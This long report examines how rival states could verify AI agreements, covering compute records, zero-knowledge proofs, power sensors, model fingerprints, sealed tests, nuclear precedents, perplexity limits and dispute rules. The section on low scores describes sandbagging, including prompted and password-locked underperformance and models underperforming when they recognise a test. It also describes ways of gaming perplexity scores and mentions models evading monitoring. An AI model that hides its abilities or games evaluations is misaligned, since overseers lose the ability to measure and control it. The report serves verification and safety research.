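The result won't always be a clear pass or fail either. If the prover can't produce data that matches a hash, it has failed. If the re-run gives a different result, the declaration may be false or a machine may have malfunctioned. If the three clusters disagree, there is no result, and an agreement would have to treat that as an unanswered query, like a timeout from the Prüm router.

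### How much should the records contain?

In the MIRI paper, Cankaya sets the ambitious standard that records should identify every forward pass, meaning each time data goes through a model, because auditors can't tell from a total in FLOP whether a state used an unapproved model or used an approved one for a forbidden purpose. Detailed records would also let auditors recheck old evidence with better software, so a state that cheated would have to anticipate tests that didn't exist yet.

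Cankaya published the paper as a draft and asked readers whether it was trying to do too much. One replied that the proposal would fail without reliable tracking of chips, because a government and its companies could build a data centre that the verifier didn't know about. Cankaya agreed that the problem was important but left it out of the proposal as mostly political.

If an agreement limits only training, a verifier may not need complete records. Scher and Thiergart describe a simpler check that restricts communication between groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could have fast connections inside it but only a slow one to the rest of the data centre. The slow connection could carry text to and from customers, but it would be too slow for the large updates that chips exchange during training. At ten megabytes a second, a single full update to a model with a trillion weights, with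 one byte per weight, would take more than a day to send. The verifier could check the connections without seeing any code. However, researchers keep finding ways to train with smaller and less frequent updates, which weakens this check.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of training

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for a trusted facility, because the developer would do all the work on its own computers and hand over the proof. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite a 2025 estimate by Baker and colleagues that producing the proof would take about 500,000 times as much computation as the training itself. On the same chips, a three-month run would take about 125,000 years to prove. The developer would also have to reveal the model's architecture (the arrangement of its layers), which companies often keep secret.

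Existing systems also prove a slightly different calculation from the one the chips ran. They work with whole numbers, so they first convert the model into a form without the rounding that AI chips do. That may be acceptable for checking what a model wrote, but it is a serious flaw if the aim is to check which operations the chips performed.

In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argued that a different design could avoid these problems. Before training, the developer commits to its training plan, its data and its starting weights. During training, the chips hash some of their intermediate results, and devices on the cables between machines hash the messages, which makes it harder to fabricate a run. An auditor then chooses a training step. The developer repeats that step on its own chips, outside the proof, and proves only that randomly chosen numbers from it are correct, without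 revealing the architecture. If at least 1% of the numbers in a set are wrong, checking 4,605 of them will miss the problem about once in 10^20 attempts.

The design could also answer a threshold query directly. Each proof adds the FLOP from one step to a running total and shows that the total is still below the agreed limit. If a run went over the limit, the developer could no longer produce a valid proof. In the basic version the total is public, which reveals more than a yes or no, but the same method could prove that the total was below the limit without revealing the total itself.

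Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the design would add about 2 to 10% to the cost of training a model like Llama 3.1 405B, and that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months. Nobody has built such a system, and the estimates depend on solving thirteen open problems. The riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust each weight, for models of a useful size. If that fails, the design will need rethinking. At the recent rate of growth, the computing used for leading models would increase 64-fold during those 36 months.

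The first version would not cover mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. Several leading models, including DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, work this way.

In the more recent *zkLLMPoT*, Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026) still consider the full training of a large language model too computationally demanding to prove. Their system instead proves how well a finished model performs, and its main calculations for a model with 13 billion weights took 131 seconds to prove. It can't show how much computing was used to train the model.

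### Did any run exceed 10^26 FLOP?

Suppose a declared cluster has 20,000 H100 chips, and the verifier asks whether any training run there exceeded 10^26 FLOP in the past 90 days. The most that the cluster could have done is:

number of chips × operations per second × seconds

Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds. If each chip sustained 400 trillion operations a second, the total would be about 6.2 × 10^25 operations, so the answer would have to be no. But the verifier can't assume the chips ran at an ordinary speed. An H100 can in theory do nearly 1,000 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers, which raises the ceiling to about 1.6 × 10^26, so the chip count and the dates don't settle the question.

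The verifier could settle it by finding out what else the chips were doing. The cluster had 43.2 million chip-hours available (a chip-hour is one chip running for an hour). Suppose the prover declares that 60% of them were used to answer customers' requests, and sampled re-runs support this. That leaves 17.3 million chip-hours, which could produce at most 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP even at full speed, so the answer is now a reliable no. Scher and Thiergart describe this kind of argument, in which the prover shows that a data centre has too few unexplained chip-hours left for a violation.

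The argument depends on several further facts:

- **The precision.** An H100 works about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers. The unexplained chip-hours could then produce 1.2 × 10^26 operations, so the agreement has to say how to count them.
- **The efficiency of the other work.** If the prover could have answered its customers with 40% of the chip-hours instead of 60%, it would have room for another 3.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Baker and colleagues therefore suggest looking for declared work that seems unnecessarily slow.
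- **Double counting.** A prover could use the same job to explain the time of two different groups of chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposed processor, sealed in a tamper-proof enclosure, that would track FLOP and prevent this.
- **The dates.** A run that began in the previous quarter could cross the limit without exceeding the ceiling for either quarter.

Sensors could test the prover's account of how it used the chips. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded the electric current of a GPU while it was idle, training or answering requests. Software that had learned the pattern of permitted work caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among requests, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 20,000 sensors would raise about 55,000 false alarms a day. The method can also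 fail without warning if the prover secretly trains a model while the software is learning what permitted work looks like.

Measurements of a whole data centre's power may be easier to misread. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tested five kinds of non-training work that resembled training. All three of its detection rules classified each kind as training at least 97% of the time. Power readings can help a verifier decide where to look, but an accusation would need stronger evidence.

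### Runs split across sites

A yes/no question about one cluster is easy to evade. If a state divides a run of 2 × 10^26 FLOP equally among five clusters, each one does 4 × 10^25, and the state can truthfully report that each stayed below the limit. The verifier has to ask about the whole run, which means adding up the work done across clusters.

The network records could help, because clusters that train a model together have to exchange updates. Data that left one site would enter another, so the two sites' hashes might match. A private comparison of the two lists of hashes could reveal the connection without revealing the data. But the hashes would match only if both devices divided the data into the same batches, and a prover could prevent a match by encrypting the data differently for each site. Checking samples of the traffic would be more reliable.

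Scher and Thiergart warn that groups of around 5,000 chips could together carry out a large run, so a verifier may have to monitor fairly small data centres. The zero-knowledge design doesn't yet cover training at several sites. If one site is undeclared, its share of the work won't appear in any of these records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect hidden sites to become the weakest point of an agreement as violations require less computing.

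### Computing after the initial training

Developers usually keep training a model after pre-training, the long first stage. In reinforcement learning, for example, the model attempts many problems and the developer adjusts its weights according to how well it did. Much of the computing goes into producing the attempts, and this work looks very much like answering customers' requests.

An agreement would have to say whether the attempts count toward a compute limit. Suppose pre-training takes 8 × 10^25 FLOP, and reinforcement learning takes another 2.5 × 10^25 for the attempts and 0.5 × 10^25 for the adjustments. The model is over a limit of 10^26 FLOP only if the attempts count.

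The running total also has to carry over from one training stage to the next. Otherwise, the developer could present a nearly finished model as a new starting point and reset the count to zero. To prevent this, the developer could commit to the weights at the end of each stage and prove that the next stage began with those weights. A state could also download a model that somebody else trained, train it further and truthfully say that its own computers had never come near the limit, so the agreement would need a rule for the FLOP that the original developer had used.

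Sampling can work for these later stages too. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a system for fine-tuning, in which a company trains an existing model further for a customer. The system divides the model's layers into blocks, records the data that passes between them and gives the customer hashes of that data. The customer can later choose which layers and training steps to check. This makes each check smaller, but it doesn't reveal whether the company also trained the model somewhere else.

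## Could queries check what a model can do?

A limit on training compute doesn't reliably limit what the trained model can do. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports a December 2026 disclosure by Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models. Anthropic said that most of the models it released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI. If a verifier had asked whether any of those models' training runs exceeded 10^26 FLOP, the truthful answer would have been no.

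A government that worries about a model's abilities therefore has to ask about the model itself. It may want to know whether the other state is using the model it declared and tested, and whether that model's abilities exceed an agreed limit. It needs both answers, because a test result is of little use if the other state then uses a different model.

### Is it the same model?

The simplest way to check that a model is the one declared is to hash its weights. The prover registers the hash when it declares the model. Later, hardware that both sides trust hashes the weights in use, and the verifier compares the two hashes. Different files practically never have the same hash, so a match shows that the weights are identical.

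A no-hit shows much less than a hit, because changing the last digit of a single weight gives a completely different hash. Developers often change their models' weights by training them further or by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A cheat could even rearrange the units inside a layer, along with their connections, which would change the hash but leave the model's behavior almost exactly the same.

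How much this matters depends on what the register lists. If it lists models that have passed a test, a prover gains nothing by altering the weights, since the altered model gets a no-hit and the prover has to explain the no-hit. If it lists forbidden models, a prover can get one past the check by changing a single weight.

A chain of signed statements can account for legitimate changes to a declared model. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) proposes compressing the model inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor. The environment hashes the model before and after compression, and signs a statement that the compressed version came from the original. The verifier can then trace the compressed model back to the declared one without seeing either. The same method could cover further training.

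A list of forbidden models needs a looser matching rule. Model fingerprints could provide one, though researchers have developed them mainly to help companies prove that someone has copied their models. *SELF* (Zhang, Xu and Zheng, 2025) bases its fingerprint on the singular values of a model's weights, which measure how strongly a grid of numbers stretches its inputs. The grid with rows (3, 0) and (0, 1) has singular values 3 and 1, and so does the same grid with its rows swapped, so reordering rows of weights doesn't hide the model. Zhang and colleagues report that their fingerprint also survives compression and further training, and that it produces fewer false matches than earlier methods.

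Other fingerprints need only the model's answers. In *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) add a string of characters to a request for a random word. They adjust the string until the original model slightly prefers one chosen word to another, and repeat this for many pairs of words. Models derived from the original tend to keep its preferences. If an unrelated model chose at random between the words in 100 pairs, it would agree with the original on 75 or more pairs only about once in 3.5 million tests. Real models don't choose at random, so Hu and colleagues set the threshold for a match by testing models they know are unrelated.

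The method was tested on five original models, 463 versions that had received further training and 230 compressed versions. It recognised most of the derived models, with a false-match rate close to zero. Most of the versions it missed had become much worse at standard tests, which suggests that ordinary changes rarely remove the fingerprint without damaging the model.

An earlier method did less well. Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to random prompts to test whether one model was derived from another. The test found 80 to 90% of the derived models, and 90 to 95% of its identifications were correct.

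As with DNA matching, even a low error rate produces many false matches if there are enough comparisons. If one comparison in 1,000 gave a false match, comparing each of 50 forbidden models with each of 2,000 models in use would produce about 100 false matches.

Fingerprints also have weaknesses that matter more between rival governments than between companies. A prover that knew the prompts could presumably train its model to answer them differently, so the verifier would need new ones for each check. Making them takes full access to the original model, so the verifier would need to have built the model itself or be able to work inside sealed hardware. Zhang and colleagues warn that some methods also let someone construct a fingerprint that matches a model they have no connection with. A government could use such a fingerprint to falsely accuse a rival of running a forbidden model.

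### A sealed test

Testing what a model can do normally requires one side to show the other something valuable. A verifier that gets the weights can copy the model, while giving the prover the questions lets it train the model to produce whatever answers the prover wants. Questions about weapons may also be too dangerous to share.

A trusted execution environment can keep both secret. In the version that Schnabl and colleagues propose, the test works as follows:

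1. A fresh environment starts from published software, creates an encryption key and proves which software it is running.
2. The developer encrypts the model and sends it in. The auditor does the same with the questions and the code that marks the answers.
3. The environment runs the test in a closed compartment, so neither the model nor the marking code can interfere with the rest of the system.
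4. It releases one overall result, with a signed statement that links the result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions.
5. The statement goes into a public log. Each session starts with empty memory, so nothing remains from the last one.

When someone later uses the model in another such environment, the hardware compares the model's hash with the one in the log and runs the model only if they match. This links the tested model to the one in use, but only on this type of hardware. For ordinary chips, the verifier would have to rely on something like the re-run samples of recorded work.

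In this design, the auditor shows the marking code only to a regulator. Rival states would need to agree on the code and keep only the questions secret, because malicious code could read the model's weights and hide information about them in the result. Releasing only "pass" or "fail" would limit the leak to one bit per test.

Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype and used it to test a small model, the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1, with 500 prompts from each of three standard tests. The sealed prototype worked, but it produced only 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary AI chip, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of 12 cents. At that speed, a million-token test would take more than six days. Most of the slowdown came from using general-purpose processors, and a version on AI chips with sealed memory might cost only about five times as much as an unsealed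 test. However, the technology available in 2025 could not spread one model across several chips, which the largest models require.

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried a similar arrangement with Anthropic and the UK's AI safety institute in 2024. They used a small public model instead of a secret one, so the trial showed that the procedure worked but put no real secrets at risk.

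A pass or fail result also doesn't show how close the model came to the limit. Suppose the limit is 50% and the test has 500 questions. A model that would get 48% right in the long run complies, but it has about a 17% chance of scoring above 50% and failing. With 5,000 questions, the chance falls to about 0.2%. The two states would have to weigh the burden of a longer test against the risk of false accusations.

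### Testing a warhead without seeing it

Nuclear inspectors have faced almost the same problem. Under a treaty that limits warheads, they need to confirm that an object in a container is a warhead and not a dummy. Measuring its radiation would confirm this, but would also reveal secrets of the warhead's design.

Governments' usual answer was an information barrier, a closed box that contains a detector and a computer and shows only a green or a red light. Some boxes test for attributes, such as whether the object contains more than an agreed mass of weapons-grade plutonium. Others compare the object with a template, a warhead that both sides accept as genuine. An attribute test resembles checking whether an AI model's abilities exceed a limit, while a template test resembles checking the model's fingerprint.

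The United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency worked on such devices from 1996 to 2002 but never used them in real inspections. One difficulty was that each side had a reason to distrust the box. The host feared that it might secretly record or transmit the measurements, and the inspectors feared that the host had rigged it to show a green light on command. Whichever side examined the box last could have tampered with it. Once the box had measured a warhead, the host would not let the inspectors take the box away to check it, because its memory might contain secrets.

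Building several identical boxes helps, because the inspectors can choose some at random to take apart and keep the others for the inspection. Britain and Norway, which began working on the problem together in 2007, jointly designed a box that was simple enough for both sides to examine. But even a simple box contains electronics, and a small hidden change to a chip is hard to find.

In 2014, Glaser, Barak and Goldston published *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, which avoids measuring the secret in the first place. A beam of neutrons passes through the object, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Before the test, the host secretly loads each detector with a starting count, chosen so that a genuine warhead will bring every detector to the same total. Here is a simplified example with three detectors and a total of 1,000:

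| Detector | Secret starting count | Added by a genuine warhead | Total | Added by a fake | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 700 | 300 | 1,000 | 450 | 1,150 |
| B | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 700 | 1,000 |
| C | 500 | 500 | 1,000 | 380 | 880 |

If the warhead is genuine, the inspectors see totals of 1,000 everywhere, plus or minus random variation of about 32, and learn nothing about its design. A fake gives uneven totals that reveal something about the object, so the host's secrets are protected only if it tells the truth.

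A dishonest host could choose starting counts that suit the fake. The host therefore has to prepare two sets of detectors, and the inspectors decide at random which set to use on the template and which on the object they are checking. If one set suits only the fake, there is a 50% chance that the inspectors will use it on the template and get uneven totals. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is 1 in 32.

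The detectors can be tubes of gel in which neutrons create visible bubbles. They have no electronics to rig, and the inspectors can examine them afterwards. Glaser and colleagues tested the idea in computer simulations. Two years later, Philippe, Goldston and others demonstrated it with real neutrons, using blocks of aluminium and steel instead of a warhead.

Even a perfect match proves only that the object is like the template. The inspectors still need a reason to believe that the template is genuine, so they might choose one at random from a missile on active duty. Similarly, a verifier could select a model that millions of people already use and compare the tested model with it, which would make it harder for the prover to submit a weaker model.

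The rest of the method is harder to transfer. An AI model can't be tested with something as simple as a tube of gel, so both sides would have to trust a complicated processor. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on several manufacturers' hardware and letting each side decide which result to believe. Chinese and American verifiers could then each rely on a processor made in their own country. But every processor would hold the prover's weights, and a single faulty one would be enough to leak them.

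A warhead also can't change its radiation because inspectors are present, whereas a model can give worse answers during a test.

### A low score is easy to fake

Unlike an exam candidate, the prover wants a low score, and a developer can train a model to do badly on purpose, which AI researchers call sandbagging. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij and colleagues prompted two leading models of the time, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, to do badly on questions about dangerous knowledge. Both did so while still performing well on harmless questions. The researchers also trained models to hide dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password.

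A model might also underperform without instruction from its developer if it recognises that it is being tested. An honest prover could then report a score that is too low.

Detecting sandbagging is difficult. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), a study led by the UK AI Security Institute, one team prepared five models, some of which hid their abilities, and another team could not reliably identify which ones. Training was more effective. A single correct demonstration of the task was enough to restore the sandbagging models to full performance. However, the training also improved some models that had not been sandbagging, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been hiding its abilities.

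That ambiguity matters less for a treaty limit, because the verifier doesn't have to prove that anyone cheated. It can briefly train a copy of the model inside the sealed environment, test it again and count the higher score. This would also work for a model that can answer the questions but refuses to. The prover might object that the training taught the model something new, which would be reasonable after thousands of examples but not after one. The larger problem is that training takes more memory than testing, and sealed hardware already has trouble running large models.

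Scores also depend on how testers set up the test. In the prototype by Schnabl and colleagues, the compressed Llama model got 51.4% on a test of general knowledge. The uncompressed model got 58.9%, and its published score with five worked examples in the prompt was 66.7%. If the limit had been 60%, the prover could have stayed under it by choosing either of the first two set-ups. Giving the model tools such as a calculator or a search engine, or letting it work on a problem for longer, can make a similar difference.

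The agreement could require testing the model in several set-ups and counting the best score. The verifier would want to bring its own prompts, since the prover has no reason to look for good ones. Some tools would be hard to include. For example, a sealed environment can't let the model search the live internet, though it could contain a stored copy of some websites. People will also keep finding better ways to use a model after it has passed, so the states could set the limit low enough to leave a margin and retest a sealed copy of the weights every six months.

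None of this can prove that a model lacks an ability. Suppose the verifier thinks there is a 30% chance that a model exceeds the limit, and the test would miss half of the models that do. A pass then lowers the probability only to about 18%, by the same arithmetic as for a no-hit. Easier questions can give stronger evidence. If a model can't answer basic questions about growing a virus, even after training, it probably can't guide a beginner through the whole process. But many harmless models could answer basic questions and would therefore fail the test, and their developers would want another way to show that they are safe.

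A high score is much better evidence that a model has an ability than a low score is that it lacks the ability. If the questions really were secret, a model that answers them correctly has the ability. The test is therefore more useful for detecting a violation than for confirming compliance.

### One number for every model?

In November 2026 the American company OpenAI suggested that developers compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and doesn't require anyone to write questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), argued for this in *Perplexity and Intelligence*.

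To calculate a model's loss, or log-perplexity, testers give it a text and record the probability it assigned to each token before seeing that token. Each token adds a penalty, which is higher when the model thought the token less likely. A probability of one in four gives a penalty of 1.39, the natural logarithm of 4, and a probability of one in two gives 0.69. The loss is the average penalty, so lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, and OpenAI's latest models score below 0.8, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*.

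Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at around 0.68 to 0.70 (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). He wants developers to agree on limits, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not to cross them until they can better understand and monitor what their models do. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who run OpenAI, endorsed the idea on 30 November and called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

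Perplexity would suit a threshold query well. A sealed environment could run the model on a secret text, calculate the perplexity and report only whether it was below the threshold. Nobody would have to judge the quality of an answer, and the model could not refuse to give one.

The two sides would first have to agree on the units. Suppose one model treats a word as a single token and gives it a probability of 1 in 16, for a penalty of 2.77. Another splits the word into two tokens and gives each a probability of 1 in 4, for two penalties of 1.39. Both predicted the word equally well, but the second model's average penalty per token is half as large. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word than OpenAI's, so they would appear much closer to any fixed limit. OpenAI researchers replied that adjusting for this was easy, and dividing the total penalty by the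 number of characters would largely solve it.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raised the more serious objections. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) welcomed OpenAI's disclosure and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but argued that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit.

A limit on loss ignores reinforcement learning, which comes after pre-training. 凤凰网 reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal scale of general capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against 149 for o3, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argues that developers could make the loss look worse while barely reducing the model's abilities. A limit on pre-training would also push developers to do more reinforcement learning,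 which may be more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. Anthropic has evidence that flawed training exercises contributed to some recent incidents.

Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. Among 19 models that anyone can download, released between January 2025 and July 2026, capability scores at equal perplexity rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52% of the 13.3-point yearly rise in the best scores overall. A limit might therefore roughly halve the rate of progress but would not stop it. The 52% has a wide uncertainty range, from 35 to 75%, and Ivanov doubts whether the result would hold for the leading companies' models, especially if a limit made them put all their effort into later training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure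 of Intelligence*, similarly observes that OpenAI's own perplexity figures hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later and was far more capable.

Gaming is another form of sandbagging, since the prover again wants a bad score. Suppose a model gives the correct token a probability of 90%, for a penalty of 0.11. The developer could adjust the final step so that the model gives it only 50%, for a penalty of 0.69, and spreads the rest over many other tokens. The correct token would still be the most likely one, so a user who always took the most likely token would notice no difference. A verifier could undo this trick by rescaling the probabilities before calculating the score, but it would have to anticipate other tricks. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never outputs the letter Z, which has infinite perplexity but could still be extremely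 capable.

Davidmanheim thinks perplexity is still harder to manipulate than most alternatives, except by sabotage. That may be good enough for companies that mostly trust one another, but a rival state would worry about sabotage.

Kaplan would track loss and three other measures: the capability of the finished model, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Sealed tests could cover the first two, though sandbagging would be a problem. The third depends on how a company's researchers work and what they achieve, so no test of the model alone could measure it.

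## What rules would rival states need?

Italy missed the deadline for the police exchange by ten years, and the European Commission sued it in a court whose rulings every EU member has to obey. No court has that power over the United States and China. The United States withdrew its general acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction in 1986, while Nicaragua was suing it there. In 2016, China rejected a tribunal's ruling against its claims in the South China Sea.

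EU members also share data protection law, and each has an independent authority that can investigate how the police use their files. These authorities protect privacy and don't check that databases are complete, but they can find out what happened to a query. Police forces also rarely gain anything by lying about foreign suspects in crimes such as burglary.

Rival states would have to rely mostly on reciprocity, with each answering the other's queries so that its own get answered. Wagman (2026) argues in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI* that a pact doesn't need trust, as long as each side is confident enough that the other is also constrained. If one state stops answering, the obvious penalty is for its rival to stop too. That penalty is weak against a state with excellent spies and satellites, because it would lose less information.

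Each state would also need an office with the authority to answer queries, because a 48-hour deadline would be hard to meet if several agencies had to approve each reply. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* names eight Chinese government and military bodies with a stake in AI, and finds that none is clearly in charge of evaluating the risks of the most advanced models.

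### Who carries the question?

Two states could connect their systems directly, as EU police forces still do. They could instead run a router together, or let a neutral body compare their records. Each arrangement gives different people the power to interfere with a query:

| | Direct links | Jointly run router | Neutral body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can see it? | The requested state | The requested state; the router's staff see at least who asked and when | The body's staff |
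| Who can block it? | The requested state | The requested state, or either state by shutting down the router | The body, its host country, or a state that withholds its records |
| Who can alter it or the answer? | The requested state can falsify its answer | The same, plus the router's staff if the messages are unsigned | The body, or anyone who hacks it |

Private set intersection could hide the serial number from all of them, and digital signatures would reveal any change to a message in transit. But cryptography can't force anyone to deliver a message or reply to it.

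The United States and the Soviet Union chose direct links in 1987, when they agreed to set up centres in Washington and Moscow to exchange notices about missiles. Direct links don't require trust in a third party, but they also mean that no third party witnesses the exchange. If one state claims to have sent a query and the other claims that nothing arrived, neither can prove its claim.

A jointly run router would give both sides the same record. The closest precedent is ABACC, an agency that Argentina and Brazil created in 1991 after years of nuclear rivalry. Inspectors from each country check the other's nuclear sites for the agency. It has lasted more than three decades, although the two governments had begun to reconcile before they created it.

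A neutral body that held the manufacturers' sales records as well as both registers could notice omissions without waiting for a question, but it would also hold both sides' secrets. The UN Scientific Advisory Board acknowledges that rivals may not find an auditor they all trust, and suggests neutral data centres that the parties build and guard together. Harack favours a similar facility for the most sensitive checks, because today's sealed hardware is designed for commercial use and might not withstand an attack by a great power.

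The router looks like the best choice for everyday queries, since nobody has to trust it with the contents. A neutral data centre could then handle only the records the two states disagree about.

### Powers that nobody uses

Arms control agreements contain strong follow-up powers, but states have hardly used some of them. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can ask for a "special inspection" when a state's declarations and explanations don't give it enough information. In 1992 Romania's new government invited one to investigate secret plutonium work by the old regime. In February 1993 the agency demanded one in North Korea. Samples of plutonium and nuclear waste didn't fit the country's account of how much plutonium it had separated, so the inspectors wanted to see two suspected waste sites. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation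 Treaty. The agency referred the case to the UN Security Council, which asked North Korea to reconsider, but the country went on to test a nuclear weapon in 2006.

The comparison of records had worked in North Korea. The follow-up failed because nobody was prepared to force the country to accept it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere in another member's territory, and the other member has no right to refuse. The convention's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours. Yet no member requested one in the convention's first 25 years. A government that asks for one makes a public accusation and may expose its sources, and it will be embarrassed if the inspectors find nothing.

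Under the nuclear test ban treaty, a country that suspects a violation would have to persuade at least 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's council to approve an inspection. No inspection has taken place, because the treaty can't enter into force until every country on a list that includes the United States and China has ratified it. Its monitoring stations already work, though, and detected all six of North Korea's nuclear tests.

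Inspections that don't require an accusation have a much better record. Under the New START treaty, the United States and Russia could each conduct up to 18 inspections a year on the other's territory without giving a reason. Together they carried out more than 300 between 2011 and 2020. Russia refused to resume them after the pandemic and suspended its participation in the treaty in 2023, so even routine inspections depend on both states wanting the agreement to continue.

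An annual quota would suit AI queries for two more reasons. First, an agreement between two countries has no council to approve inspections, and any vote between them would be a tie. Second, a quota protects intelligence sources. If the verifier visits fifteen randomly chosen data centres and three suspicious ones each year, the prover can't easily tell which three were the suspicious ones.

### Refusal, delay and disputed matches

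The time limit for an explanation should depend on how quickly the evidence can disappear. The Chemical Weapons Convention gives a state ten days to answer a request for clarification. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty would allow 48 hours, since radioactive gases disperse and decay. Chips could disappear even faster. The 3,200 chips needed for a training run of 10^25 FLOP would fit into 400 servers, which a few lorries could remove overnight.

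Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, as much as five days can pass between the first notice of a challenge inspection and entry to the site, which would be far too slow for an AI agreement. The convention partly compensates by requiring the host to record vehicles leaving the site and letting inspectors monitor the exits. An AI agreement could ban the removal of any equipment once the verifier has requested a visit, and let the verifier watch the site by satellite or camera.

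Some refusals will be honest, since a state may have a military secret in the same building as its chips. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows the host to cover equipment and log off computers, but the host must then make every reasonable effort to show its compliance another way. For chips, soldiers could wheel the chosen servers into an empty room, where inspectors could read the serial numbers without seeing the rest of the building. The agreement should also allow a fixed number of hours a year for breakdowns. After that, an unanswered query about a chip should count as a no-hit.

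Rival states would need a routine procedure for no-hits caused by clerical errors. Suppose a verifier asks about 10,000 randomly chosen chips a year from the manufacturer's sales list, and one entry in 1,000 contains a mistake. An honest state would then produce about ten unexplained no-hits a year. If each led to a public accusation, the agreement would not last long. The two states could instead investigate each one privately and call a political meeting only if the year's total reached 20. An honest state would reach 20 by chance about once in 300 years. A state that had also left out one chip in 1,000 on purpose would reach it in about half of all years.

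When the two states can't agree about a match, they could go through these steps:

1. The verifier checks its copy of the serial number, and the prover checks its register for similar numbers.
2. The prover opens the sealed entry, or states in writing that it has none.
3. Technicians from both countries examine the evidence together, in the neutral data centre if it is secret.
4. If they still disagree, the verifier uses one of its inspections.
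5. The case goes to a political commission only after an inspection, or after the prover refuses one.

The order matters because politicians find it hard to retract an accusation. In August 1997, American officials suspected that Russia had secretly tested a nuclear weapon in the Arctic. Seismologists showed that the tremor came from beneath the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the test site, and by November the CIA had accepted that the event was not a nuclear explosion. Independent scientists could settle the question because they had their own seismic records.

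A dispute can last much longer if one side controls the evidence. In 1983 the United States accused the Soviet Union of building a radar in Siberia that broke the treaty on missile defences. The two countries had a joint commission for such complaints, but the Soviet government did not admit the violation until 1989.

These steps don't determine what should happen to a state that has cheated. Wasil and colleagues suggest matching the response to the severity of the violation, but they leave the question to future research, along with how an international body should make its decisions.

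### Rules from the police system's failures

Most of the police system's problems came from delay, poor statistics and careless or unequal use, so rules could address them. The rules would be less effective against a state trying to cheat.

A state should have to pass an entry test, showing that it has the necessary laws, staff and software, before it can ask any questions. A state that cheated by keeping an incomplete register would still pass. Repeating the test without warning would catch neglect but probably not a well-planned fraud.

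The router could require states to answer each query automatically within minutes and to explain any no-hit within 48 hours. These deadlines would work fairly well against a cheating state because the router would record any late answer, whatever the excuse. But the state would also know how long it had to move the evidence.

Each state should have to publish the numbers of queries, answers, timeouts and no-hits, and how many of the no-hits it has explained. A cheating state could not falsify the totals that the router also counted. It could still invent explanations, so the other state would have to confirm each explanation before the no-hit counted as resolved.

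Both states should keep a copy of the router's log, with entries chained by hashes so that neither can change an old entry without the other being able to detect it. This rule would hold up better than the others if one state cheated, but even a perfect log of queries would contain no information about chips that neither state has asked about.

The software should reject any type of question that both states have not approved in writing, and every approval should expire after about three years. The EU has a legislature that can expand the scope of information sharing by majority vote, whereas either rival state could prevent expansion by letting an approval lapse. This rule protects the prover from new types of questions, but it can't stop the verifier from secretly using old answers for another purpose, such as choosing military targets.

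### Planted test records

A verifier can also ask questions it already knows the answer to. Some forensic laboratories test their own staff this way. The Houston Forensic Science Center, for example, mixes invented cases with real ones so that analysts don't know when someone is testing them.

For a chip register, the verifier would need two types of planted query. One would use the serial number of a chip that inspectors had recently seen in a declared data centre. A no-hit would mean that the search was faulty or someone had deleted the entry. The other would use the serial number of a genuine chip the manufacturer had kept in a warehouse abroad. This should return a no-hit, so a hit would suggest that the prover had rigged its system to give reassuring answers. If the system returned a hit for one in ten absent chips, 29 queries of this second type would have a 95% chance of exposing it.

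The test works only if the prover can't read the numbers. Otherwise, it would know which chips it really had and could answer the planted queries honestly while lying about the chips it was hiding. Private set intersection would prevent this.

A prover could still enter a secret chip in its register under the address of a declared data centre. A query for that chip would return a hit, and only a visit to the address would reveal that the chip wasn't there. Planted records therefore show whether the system correctly reports what is in the register, but not whether the register itself is accurate.

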